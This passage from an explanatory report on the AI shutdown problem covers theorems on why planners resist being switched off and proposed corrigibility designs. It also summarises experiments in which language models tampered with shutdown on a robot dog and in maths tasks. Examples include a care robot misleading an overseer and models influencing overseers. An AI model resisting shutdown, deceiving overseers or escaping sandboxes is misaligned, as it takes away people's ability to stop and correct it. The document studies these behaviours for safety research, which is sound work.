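The Second Theorem suggests that a useful machine will rarely lack a preference. It keeps the assumptions about other options and about A, B and C, and adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects the machine either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines a machine that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It can discover from 0 to 5 facts in a short run or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in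 a short one. For each short run, there can therefore be at most one long run that leaves the machine indifferent, so it is indifferent about at most 6 pairs and has a preference in at least 30. In many of those 30 or more cases, pressing the button or keeping it unpressed would give the machine something it prefers.

The Third Theorem accounts for what a machine gives up by tampering, which the First Theorem leaves out. It assumes completeness, and also that the machine cares only about how well it does at each step and when the shutdown comes. Suppose the machine is patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first, and that one more step without discoveries before a shutdown makes no difference to it. It will then give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of 101 later. A more patient machine will give up more, but a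 machine with no patience can't do anything that takes planning.

To be sure that a machine will leave its button alone, a designer must therefore make it violate at least one of the assumptions. Thornley examines each and finds none that a robot could clearly violate while remaining both safe and useful. The most obvious option is to train the robot to dislike tampering, which would violate the assumption that it is indifferent, but the dislike it learns may be too narrow. A robot trained not to hold a door shut against its owner may have learned only to leave doors alone, and may still carry the basket out of earshot. The dislike could also be too weak to outweigh an unusually valuable job.

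In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) derive the same conflict by assuming that preferences about the shutdown are independent of preferences about the task. An owner's preferences are not independent in this way, because she wants the robot to shut down if she has told it to and to keep working if she hasn't. To resolve the conflict, they propose giving the shutdown order absolute priority over the task.

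### Which robots the argument applies to

The argument applies only to a planner that can predict that it will be stopped, make that less likely, and choose by comparing outcomes, so it doesn't cover a robot vacuum with a fixed routine. The vacuum may drive under a sofa just as its owner reaches for the button, but it would have driven there anyway. Thornley makes the same point about MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero has no information that people can shut it down and no way to prevent it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want.

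Calling such a vacuum corrigible would overstate what it does. It doesn't hinder a stop, but the same is true of simple appliances like kettles, and it reports a broken button only if someone has programmed it to.

A vacuum that learns from trial and error is a less clear case. Suppose it earns a reward for each square metre it cleans, and the family tends to stop it in the kitchen, where the noise bothers them. It may learn to put off the kitchen because runs that go there end early. The family would then find it harder to interrupt, even though its software would only hold a low score for the kitchen and would not explicitly represent a person pressing a button.

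The vision-language-action models that kept moving after an instruction to remain still don't fit the argument either, because the tests gave no sign that they predicted being stopped. A large language model used as a planner fits better, because it can describe the owner, the button and what happens to the laundry if she presses it. Experiments would have to show whether it also ranks outcomes consistently enough to act on them.

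A tester could look for the incentive by changing only *p*. She could run the laundry robot many times in the same house, with instructions in half of the runs saying that the owner can't interrupt that day. If the robot takes the basket to the bedroom equally often in both cases, it probably goes there because the bigger bed is better for folding. If it goes there mainly when the owner might interrupt, the planner is responding to the possibility of being stopped.

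### Whether a stop order changes the preference

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that Thornley's First Theorem describes a machine nobody has yet asked to stop. He compares the machine to his dog. When the dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it prefers to eat it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it and does. In the same way, a machine may generally prefer to keep running and still prefer to shut down when asked.

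Thorstad gives two reasons why a request to stop could reverse the preference. First, the request is evidence that something may be wrong, so it should lower the machine's estimate of what continuing is worth. Second, it makes continuing an act of disobedience, and a machine that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to that, even if the laundry turns out the same.

An order to stop matters most as evidence when the possible harm is large. Suppose the owner has said "stop", but the robot can still carry on behind a closed door. Carrying on is worth 10, minus 0.5 for working around the order, and stopping is worth 0. If the planner infers nothing from the order, continuing is worth 9.5. If it infers a 10 per cent chance of a fire, rated at −100, continuing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the robot stops. If the worst outcome in its model is a scorched shirt, rated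 at −5, continuing is still worth 8 at the same probability. If the owner simply wants some quiet, the robot in this example will stop only if its planner counts disobeying her as a loss of more than 9.5.

This fits Thorstad's purpose, which is to rebut the claim that a machine about to cause a human catastrophe would be difficult to shut down. His reply is strong in that case. A machine that ignores an urgent warning of catastrophe must be badly confused about what people want or nearly indifferent to it, and he is right that the theorem doesn't show that a machine would be either. His reply gives less assurance about a robot that is only a nuisance.

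The timing of the order also matters. The laundry robot moves the basket before the owner has said anything, so its planner has no request to learn from. Still, a planner that treats her orders as useful information has a reason to keep the robot within earshot.

Thorstad also questions the step from "staying on helps with almost any goal" to "almost any machine will try to stay on". A machine may have many goals at once, and respecting people's wishes may be one of them. Staying on may then help it do the laundry but be worse for its goals taken together.

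In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar put forward a different argument for resistance, based on situations that a machine never met in training. They assume that the machine is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have produced the right behaviour in training. In certain new situations, most of those goals favour avoiding a shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because current models apply general lessons to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, a robot that has learned to obey stop orders in the kitchen will probably obey them in the garage. That likelihood may be enough for a robot vacuum, but the owner of a 30 kg humanoid would want someone to test it.

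### A kind goal and the people who hold the switch

In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark (2026) argues that even a machine with a good goal can have an incentive to resist human control. He calls people's power to stop or redirect the machine a veto, and describes its effective strength as capacity times propensity. Capacity is whether the switch exists and works, and propensity is how likely people are to use it. A machine can weaken the veto without touching the switch if it makes people less inclined to press it.

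Clark subtracts the expected loss from being stopped, the *pU* of the laundry example, from what the machine could otherwise achieve. This loss is positive for almost any goal that takes time. His strongest point is that even a machine that really does aim at human welfare, and so won't harm the people it is meant to serve, may still try to influence whether they use their veto. A care robot devoted to an elderly man's wellbeing might leave its off button working and physically harm nobody, but send his daughter only cheerful reports, because otherwise she would worry and switch it off, and he would miss his walk.

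A robot has more incentive to mislead the people who can halt it when they are a small share of those whose wellbeing counts. Suppose a fleet of care robots aims to increase the total wellbeing of 10,000 people, weighted equally, and five of them are the staff who can halt the fleet. Even if misleading the five ruined their lives, the total would fall by only 0.05 per cent, and fewer interruptions could easily make up for that. In a household of two where one person can halt the robot, the same ruin would halve the total. Misleading someone about a care robot rarely ruins her life, so the real loss would be far smaller in both cases, but the home is still the less favourable setting for Clark's argument.

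He also names welfare goals to which it does not apply. If the goal forbids the machine from ever violating people's control over their own affairs, the machine may not mislead even one overseer. The same holds if misleading the overseers harms everyone, because the harm then grows with the population.

The argument requires a machine with what Clark calls a settled goal. Such a machine sees no value in being corrected, because it doesn't expect being stopped to reveal anything about its goal or prevent a mistake. Thorstad expects a reasonable machine not to assume this, and Clark accepts that a machine unsure of its goal would, under certain conditions, rather leave the decision to people. He also concedes that nobody has established how common machines with settled goals are, and that a machine with an incentive won't necessarily act on it. When people rarely have reason to intervene, managing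 them may take more effort than it is worth, and the machine then does best by complying.

The care robot therefore has a reason to keep the bad news from the daughter if its planner treats her worry only as something that could stop the walk, but a reason to tell her if the planner allows that she may have noticed something the robot missed, such as her father's limp.

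## Designs meant to make a machine accept being switched off

Researchers have proposed ways to make a planner defer to people who may have information it lacks, or to leave it with nothing to gain from avoiding a stop. These designs change the planner's objective or how it learns. They would help where a stop button doesn't, such as when a robot would otherwise carry the laundry out of earshot before its owner has said anything, but they don't replace the button.

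### Uncertainty about what the person wants

A robot tidying a kitchen finds a pile of old papers. Throwing them out is worth 10 to the owner if they are rubbish and −10 if she still needs them, and the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that they are rubbish. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses decisions of this kind as a game in which the robot can act without giving the owner a chance to stop it, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot tries to do what is best for her, but doesn't know exactly what that is.

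Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the owner never makes a mistake, she lets it throw out rubbish and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Leaving her in control of the switch is therefore worth 4 more to the robot than acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain comes from the information in her decision. Lightning that switched the robot off at random would provide no such information, so the robot would have no reason to stay exposed to it.

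Real people make mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly at a rate *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This equals 2, the value of acting at once, when *e* is 0.4. Waiting for the owner is therefore better than acting at once if the owner is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

The threshold depends on how confident the planner is. If it puts the chance of rubbish at *q*, and *q* is above one half, acting is worth 20*q* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*q* − 10*e*. Waiting is then better only when *e* < 1 − *q*, so the owner's error rate must be lower than the robot's estimate of its own. At *q* = 0.99, she must err in fewer than one in a hundred decisions. If the planner is certain, waiting gains nothing even when the owner is always right, and is worse than acting if she ever errs.

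A fixed error rate is a crude model, because people pay more attention when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who lets an action of value *U* go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* = 2, she lets through fewer than 1 per cent of actions worth −10, but about 38 per cent of those worth −1. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from waiting is

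*σ*² × (average slope of her response) − |*μ*| × (chance that she overrules its best guess).

The slope measures how strongly her decision depends on what the action is worth to her. The first term therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her reliability. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

In a home, this design makes obedience depend on how reliable the robot rates the person giving the order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say a big red off switch would be irresponsible there. A home robot using the same calculation might disregard a five-year-old who shouts "stop", although she may be the only one who has seen a cat behind its wheels. A button wired to the safety controller stops the robot regardless of how the planner rates the person pressing it.

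The design is weakest when the planner gives a high probability to something false. Carey and Everitt note that such a machine may ignore instructions if its initial beliefs about people's values are inaccurate. If the planner wrongly assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the papers being rubbish, it has almost no reason to wait, and this is when the owner most needs to stop it. The game also leaves out other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with such sources might disable its switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

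Making the planner less confident can make it more willing to accept being switched off, but a robot that is too unsure asks about even trivial actions. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerated uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. Benavoli and colleagues add that if the person sometimes errs, the robot must represent its uncertainty explicitly, which a model that outputs only a single best prediction doesn't do.

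Benavoli and colleagues also show how a careful owner can look unreliable. An owner who can't rank a child's drawing against a grandmother's letter might choose to keep the drawing on Monday and the letter on Friday. Software that forces her to choose will treat the reversal as a mistake and give her later decisions less weight. They therefore want the robot's model of her preferences to allow for options she can't compare.

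### Compensating the machine for being stopped

Another approach, called utility indifference, is to make the planner indifferent to being stopped. The planner receives a bonus when someone stops it, just large enough to make up for what it loses. Stuart Armstrong proposed this in 2010, and Soares and colleagues examined it in their 2015 paper on corrigibility.

Let *V* be the expected value of a plan if nobody stops the robot, and *S* its expected value if somebody does. The bonus is *V* − *S*. If the chance of a stop is *p*, the plan is worth

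(1 − *p*)*V* + *p*(*S* + *V* − *S*) = *V*.

The chance of a stop cancels out of the calculation, so the planner gains nothing by changing it. For the laundry robot, *V* is 10 and *S* is 0, so staying in the living room is worth 10. Hiding in the far bedroom lowers that value by 0.5, to 9.5, as does breaking a vase to get switched off. The robot therefore stays where it is and lets the owner decide whether to stop it.

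The software must recalculate the bonus for each plan, using the same estimates as the planner. If the guests cancel, for example, a finished pile might be worth only 4. With the bonus still at 10 and a 20 per cent chance of a stop, carrying on is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, which is less than the 9.5 for breaking the vase.

Even a perfectly calculated bonus makes the planner behave as though nobody will ever stop it, because every plan is worth *V* whether or not the robot is stopped. Suppose a robot can carry a pan of soup by two routes. The carpet route is worth 10 if nobody interrupts and −20 if a stop makes the robot spill the soup. The tile route is slower and worth 9, or 0 after a stop. An indifferent planner compares 10 with 9 and takes the carpet route.

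An indifferent machine also has no reason to look after its stop button. According to Carey and Everitt's summary, Soares and colleagues found that such a machine need not preserve equipment used only for shutdown, make sure it receives the right instruction, or avoid creating helpers that won't shut down. If the laundry robot can save time worth 0.1 by mending the drying rack with a spring from its stop button, its plan is worth 10.1 instead of 10, so it disables the button even though it isn't trying to prevent a stop.

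Causal indifference, a later version that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with part of this. The planner evaluates each plan as if something outside its influence decided whether a stop order comes. If the chance of a stop order is fixed at 20 per cent, the carpet is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the tiles are worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so the robot takes the tiles. Carey and Everitt credit this version with preparing the machine for a stop and giving it a reason not to build helpers that resist one. But it doesn't give the machine a reason to inform people properly. A robot that has scorched a shirt would have no reason to report the damage, though it would also gain nothing by hiding it to avoid being stopped.

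### Learning that interruptions don't distort

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong looked for learning methods that would not teach a robot to avoid interruptions. With other methods, a robot vacuum might learn to avoid a kitchen where the family keeps stopping it.

One approach treats an interruption as a moment when something else chooses the robot's action. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates this approach's definition, which calls a method safely interruptible if the robot, despite the interruptions, learns behaviour that would eventually earn the most reward if nobody interrupted it again.

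Two common methods differ on this point. Both store an estimate *Q* of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, and correct it after every step. Suppose an action earns the reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, where the robot takes the action *a*′. The methods move the estimate for the first action towards different targets:

- **Q-learning:** *r* + *γ* × (the highest *Q* of any action in *s*′)
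- **Sarsa:** *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The factor *γ* gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, even if a person forced it.

In the vacuum example, cleaning the kitchen is worth 10, turning back at the kitchen door 0 and cleaning the hall 7. The family makes the robot turn back half the time. With *γ* = 1 and no reward for reaching the door, Q-learning values the trip to the kitchen at 10, because cleaning is still the best action there. Sarsa values the trip at 5, the average of 10 and 0. The Sarsa robot therefore learns to choose the hall, while the Q-learning robot keeps going to the kitchen and turning back when the family makes it.

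Whether Q-learning has this advantage depends on how the software records a stop. If the owner cuts the power and the software logs the run as ending with a reward of zero, Q-learning also averages 10 and 0. To prevent this, the designer has to mark the stop as a forced action or leave the interrupted run out of the training data. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a test for the same problem, in which stepping on a particular square disables the interruption. A safely interruptible agent should not use that square.

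The robot also has to keep exploring. If the family sent it away every time, it would never learn the value of cleaning the kitchen. Orseau and Armstrong's set-up therefore limits the probability that an interruption takes effect early on and lets that probability approach 1 later. A robot that sometimes carries on despite a stop order would be unacceptable in a home, so this early phase would have to take place in a simulator or the maker's laboratory.

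Many newer systems don't use Q-learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the robot's behaviour directly instead of storing a value for each action, are not safely interruptible. Developers commonly use these methods to fine-tune language models. A simple change can sometimes fix them, and can also fix Sarsa. One such change is to use the action the robot would have chosen in place of the forced one.

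Safe interruptibility ensures that a robot doesn't learn to avoid interruptions from having been interrupted. A planner that already understands its stop button could still work out that hiding would help it finish the laundry. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the two lines of work as complementary, because they study which plan is best, while Orseau and Armstrong study whether interruptions interfere with learning it.

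### Ranking the stop above every other aim

A designer might instead give the planner a large penalty for evading a stop order. If the penalty is 1,000 and a folded pile is worth 10, evading an order to fold one more pile is a bad choice. But if the planner predicts that staying on will let it fold 101 more piles over the coming months, those piles are worth 1,010, and it evades the order. With a penalty of a million, it would still evade the order if it predicted 100,001 more piles.

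A task can outweigh any finite penalty for evading shutdown if its value has no upper limit. This follows from the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers: enough copies of a small amount will exceed any large one. Benavoli and colleagues drop this property and give the shutdown instruction lexical priority. The planner then ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, first by whether the robot obeyed the instruction and then, only if they tie, by the task. It therefore ranks obeying with no shirts folded above evading shutdown and folding a million.

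The top layer ranks shutting down higher only if the person has ordered it, so the robot has no general preference for being off and no reason to break a vase to get itself switched off.

If a designer can cap the value of the whole task at 100, a penalty of 1,000 for missing a shutdown order is enough to stop the robot from deliberately ignoring one, but not from taking small risks. Playing loud music while ironing might raise the chance of missing an order by 1 percentage point, which adds an expected penalty of 10. If the owner's enjoyment of the music counts for 11 in the robot's plan, the robot turns it on, even though a rule giving shutdown strict priority would forbid this.

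Giving obedience strict priority over every other goal would also rule out ordinary work, because almost everything a robot does slightly changes the chance that it will hear and carry out an order. Folding shirts, for example, makes a little noise. The robot would instead stand silently beside its owner all day, because even a one-in-a-billion improvement in the chance of obeying would count for more than finishing the laundry.

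A designer could apply the priority only to orders the robot has received. The robot would do the laundry normally until the owner says "shut down", and the planner would then discard every plan that doesn't obey. Benavoli and colleagues state a similar requirement, which makes evasion impermissible after a person has given the instruction. But this design doesn't stop a planner from moving the basket to the far bedroom at half past five, before the owner has spoken.

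Benavoli and colleagues say that the preference they want is simple to state but hard to learn from people's choices. A model trained on examples will reproduce it only approximately, and a priority that holds in 99 per cent of cases isn't strict. Ordinary code that compares the layers can enforce the order exactly, but the model still has to recognize which plans count as evasion.

One proposal for language models ranks the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) above anything the user says. If a home robot used this ranking and its maker's instructions included "always finish a task", they would outrank the owner's "stop" unless stop commands had their own layer above both the maker's instructions and the user's.

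### No preference about when the stop comes

Thornley's theorems assume that a machine's preferences are complete. His own proposal, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), deliberately drops this assumption. It proposes training machines to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is one possible course of the machine's operation, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A laundry robot trained this way would prefer six shirts before a noon shutdown to five, but would have no preference between either of these and fifty shirts before a shutdown at six in the evening.

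Under Thornley's definition, a machine prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In his ice cream example, someone may pick at random between pistachio and mint, and still pick at random when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If they valued pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, adding the chips would have made them always choose the mint.

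A robot that chose at random whether to resist being switched off would be unacceptable. Thornley replies that a competent machine in the real world never considers any shutdown time impossible. Resisting only makes a late shutdown more likely and an early one less likely, so the same shutdown times remain possible whether or not the machine resists. He adds the condition that a machine with no preference about when it shuts down won't give up anything to change these odds, just as a customer with no preference among flavours won't pay a shop to rig the wheel that picks one.

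He works this through for a machine that cares only about paperclips and can give up one clip now to resist shutdown:

| | Clips if shut down early | Clips if shut down late | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

A machine that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's machine compares the options separately for each of the two possible shutdown times, and in both cases allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting. It therefore allows shutdown even though its goal is useless. This is the proposal's main attraction, and Thornley presents the proposal as a third line of defence in case developers fail to give a machine good aims or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

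For cases where one option is better if the machine is shut down early and the other is better if it is shut down late, he derives a further rule, Neutrality+, from additional conditions. Under this rule, the machine adds up the value of each option over all possible shutdown times and ignores how likely each time is. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment.

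The argument holds only if resisting has some disadvantage for the robot. Walking to the far bedroom takes the laundry robot extra time no matter when the stop comes, so it stays in the living room. But if folding on the bigger bed saves more time than the walk takes, the robot goes to the bedroom, and its owner can't interrupt it there even though it isn't trying to avoid her.

A designer also has to decide what counts as a shutdown. For a home robot, it is better to count only a stop by a person. A flat battery then means hours in which the robot folds nothing, so it has a reason to recharge. If a flat battery also counts as a shutdown, the robot has no reason to give up ten minutes of folding to recharge, because charging only makes a later shutdown more likely.

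Another worry is that a series of trades could lead a machine with incomplete preferences to pay for something it could have had for free, and that the machine would complete its preferences to avoid this loss. Thornley answers that the machine can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it.

### Training a machine not to care about timing

The training method rewards a machine less for repeatedly choosing the same length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to collect coins on small boards of squares, called gridworlds. Each board has a button that delays the agent's shutdown. An agent plays the same board many times in a row without being able to remember its earlier choices. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

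*λ*<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*,

where *λ* is a number below 1, *a* counts how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most it could collect in a life of this length.

With *λ* = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long life in each of the first four rounds gets 0.81 times the basic reward for choosing it again in the fifth, or 1.23 times for switching to the short life. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best strategy is to choose at random and collect as much reward as possible whichever length it chooses.

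An earlier study had tried this only with a simple algorithm on a single board. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 boards and tested them on 200 unseen boards. They measured usefulness as the share of available coin value that an agent collected, given the length of its life. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.742 with both learning algorithms tested, while those trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.667 with one and 0.635 with the other. The researchers had not expected this advantage, and suggest that random choice keeps an agent from fitting its training boards too closely.

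The measure of neutrality was how randomly an agent chose between two lengths, from 0 if it always chose the same one to 1 if it chose each half the time. The ordinary agents scored 0 and the new ones about 0.75, a split of roughly 79 to 21.

Researchers also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. It delayed its shutdown in 436 of 1,000 new cases and chose the earlier shutdown in the other 564. Either way, it took the best coin available. The same model with ordinary training delayed its shutdown every time.

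The test closest to real resistance used 100 prompts in which the model could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer gave a higher expected reward but reduced oversight. The ordinary model chose to do it in 91 per cent of cases and the new one in 47 per cent. This is a large drop, but 47 per cent is about what random choice between two options would give. The model may simply have learned to randomize between lengths, which Thornley says a competent machine won't do when it decides whether to resist. A home robot that undermined supervision about half the time would be unfit for sale. Cullen and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether agents trained this way follow Neutrality+ when outcomes are uncertain.

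Thorstad objects to how much a neutral agent gives up. In one of the prompts, the agent can get a coin worth 2 in a short life or a coin worth 4 in a long one. A neutral agent averages 3 points, while an ordinary one always gets 4. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because it measures only how well an agent does within the length of life it has chosen. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 points and the ordinary one 100. Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to that of someone who refuses to pay taxes because he would be richer for not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail.

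Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from everyday usefulness. They rely on Thornley's argument that machines in the real world, where no shutdown time is ever certain, will follow Neutrality+ instead of randomizing. Such a robot would do its chores properly and give up only what it could gain by delaying its own shutdown. That loss seems small for a laundry robot, but nobody has measured it yet.

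### Shutdown as the first goal

A planner could also have shutdown as its goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early version by Martin and colleagues from 2016, in which the machine loses points for every step it runs and none while it is off. At one point per step, working for ten steps scores −10 and shutting down immediately scores 0. The machine is fairly safe, but it shuts down without doing any work.

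*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes a way to get useful work from a machine whose first goal is to be shut down. If it can't achieve that, its second goal is to do its task. The machine runs inside two nested sandboxes, software enclosures that restrict what a program can reach. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, the inner one is deliberately weak, and a button between them shuts the machine down. The machine does its task as long as it is too weak to escape the inner sandbox. If it becomes dangerously capable, it escapes and presses the button.

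A machine with any dangerous ability must be able to get out of the inner sandbox. If unrestricted internet access would be dangerous, the designers can set up a public web page that triggers a shutdown when the machine visits it. If the danger is that it could manipulate people, they can give it puzzles about what people are thinking, since solving these should be easier than manipulating someone. Conitzer prefers puzzles that a machine solves immediately or never, because people might otherwise come to depend on a machine for years before it finds the answer and switches itself off.

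He gives an informal proof that people would never create a dangerous machine under these conditions:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a machine with abilities between these two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That machine escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger machines.

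Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and doubts that all of them would hold. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability, and a machine trained to complete every objective may delay shutting down until it has finished its task. If a product kept switching itself off, its developers would also be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the shutdowns stopped.

The design suits home robots poorly. A robot whose goal is to be shut down could reach an ordinary stop button with its own arm, and would press it as soon as it was turned on. If the maker put the button out of reach, the robot might break a vase to get a person to press it. Conitzer wants the machine to shut down quickly and without disturbing anything else, but admits that this is difficult to specify precisely. A home robot can also be dangerous without being very capable. It could drop an iron on someone's foot, for example,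 without showing any ability that would open the inner sandbox.

He recommends the idea only as an addition to other safety measures, for machines whose abilities might exceed what their developers expect. With those measures in place, a machine that fails to press the button may be no worse than one without the extra goal. A company training a new planner for its robots could run such a test in its laboratory before the planner controls any motors.

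### What the designs assume and where researchers have tried them

The designs can't all be combined. Conitzer's machine prefers an early shutdown to a late one, the kind of preference Thornley's training removes. Lexical priority could be added to the off-switch game, but a planner that must obey every order no longer needs to estimate how often the owner is wrong.

Evidence from trained systems is scarce. Cullen and colleagues count three proposals with experimental support: safe interruptibility, their own method, and one that Hudson published in 2025. Hudson's method trains a machine to act as if it could reject a shutdown request without penalty, and to accept the request when it comes. Perez, who reviewed the engineering literature for his October 2026 article on the law of stopping AI, sees real progress on the problem of machines that resist shutdown, but no robust solution. None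 of the works compared here reports a trial on a physical robot.

| Design | What it assumes | Trials on learned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about what the person wants | The person errs less often than the robot, and the robot's initial beliefs aren't badly wrong | Mathematical analysis, which Benavoli and colleagues extend to models that learn preferences |
| Utility indifference | The bonus always matches the loss, and something else protects the stop button | None reported |
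| Safe interruptibility | The software records a stop as a forced action, and the robot keeps exploring | Simple learning agents |
| Lexical priority for the stop | The planner recognizes every plan that would evade an order | None reported |
| No preference between lives of different length | Resisting always costs something, and the training carries over to uncertain situations | Gridworld agents and a small language model |
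| Shutdown as the first goal | Every dangerous ability lets the machine reach its button first, and developers heed the warning | None reported |

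## Experiments on whether AI-driven machines resist being switched off

One group, Palisade Research, has tested on a physical robot whether a language model lets a person switch it off, although the group did not test any of these designs. Its 2026 *Technical Report* describes a robot dog showing shutdown resistance, in which an AI system interferes with its own shutdown. The group had earlier found shutdown resistance in software, but other researchers have since disputed the cause there.

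### The robot dog

The researchers put a large language model in control of the robot dog and told it to patrol a room. The model received images from the robot's camera and issued movement commands. A big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at the next action if pressed.

When the model saw a person press the button, it interfered with the shutdown function in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 in simulation. It interfered less often when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, but still did so in some simulated trials. Palisade Research does not name the model or give the rate under that instruction in its summary, so it is hard to say whether a newer model would do better.

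Ten trials are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 in 10, and from about 42 to 62 per cent for 52 in 100. If the true rate were 52 per cent in both settings, ten physical trials would still produce three or fewer cases about one time in seven, so the lower figure is not evidence that the model behaved better with a real body. The study shows that a language model can interfere with the shutdown of a real robot, but it gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

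The set-up also made interference possible because the model could access the software that handled its shutdown and had time to act after the button was pressed. A button wired to a separate safety controller would have given the model neither that access nor that time.

### The software study

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Each model solved a series of maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the machine down. A model counted as resisting if it bypassed the shutdown and kept solving problems.

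According to the Ukrainian news site Ukranews, eight of the thirteen models prevented the shutdown at least once in 1,000 attempts when they had no instruction about it, and six still did so when directly ordered to allow it. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 usually allowed the shutdown. According to Thorstad's summary of the results, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

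When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the message added that it should comply even if its task was unfinished. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the message said that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

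Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* seems to contradict this, reporting that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under the strictest wording. The position of the instruction probably explains the discrepancy. Schlatter and colleagues found, to their surprise, that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for a robot maker, who would naturally put "always allow a shutdown" in the system prompt, where it applies to every owner and every task.

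Thorstad doubts that these results are much evidence about catastrophes, because the models were doing harmless maths, all trials used a single kind of task, and most of the resistance after a clear instruction came from one model. The first objection matters less in a home, where the owner mostly wants to interrupt harmless chores. The second matters a great deal, because the study doesn't show that a model folding laundry would behave like one solving equations.

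### Whether unclear instructions explain the result

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the maths test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
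| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Same, with the shutdown ranked above everything else and an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| Same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to save work first, so the 7 per cent can't be compared with Schlatter and colleagues' rates. In the last three conditions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs.

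Some failures occurred when models were trying to comply. Gemini had to run the command for the next problem to shut down, but it sometimes did nothing because it took doing nothing to be the right way to accept a shutdown. In other failures, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This happened in 33 per cent of failures without the advance instruction and in 89 per cent of the far fewer failures with it.

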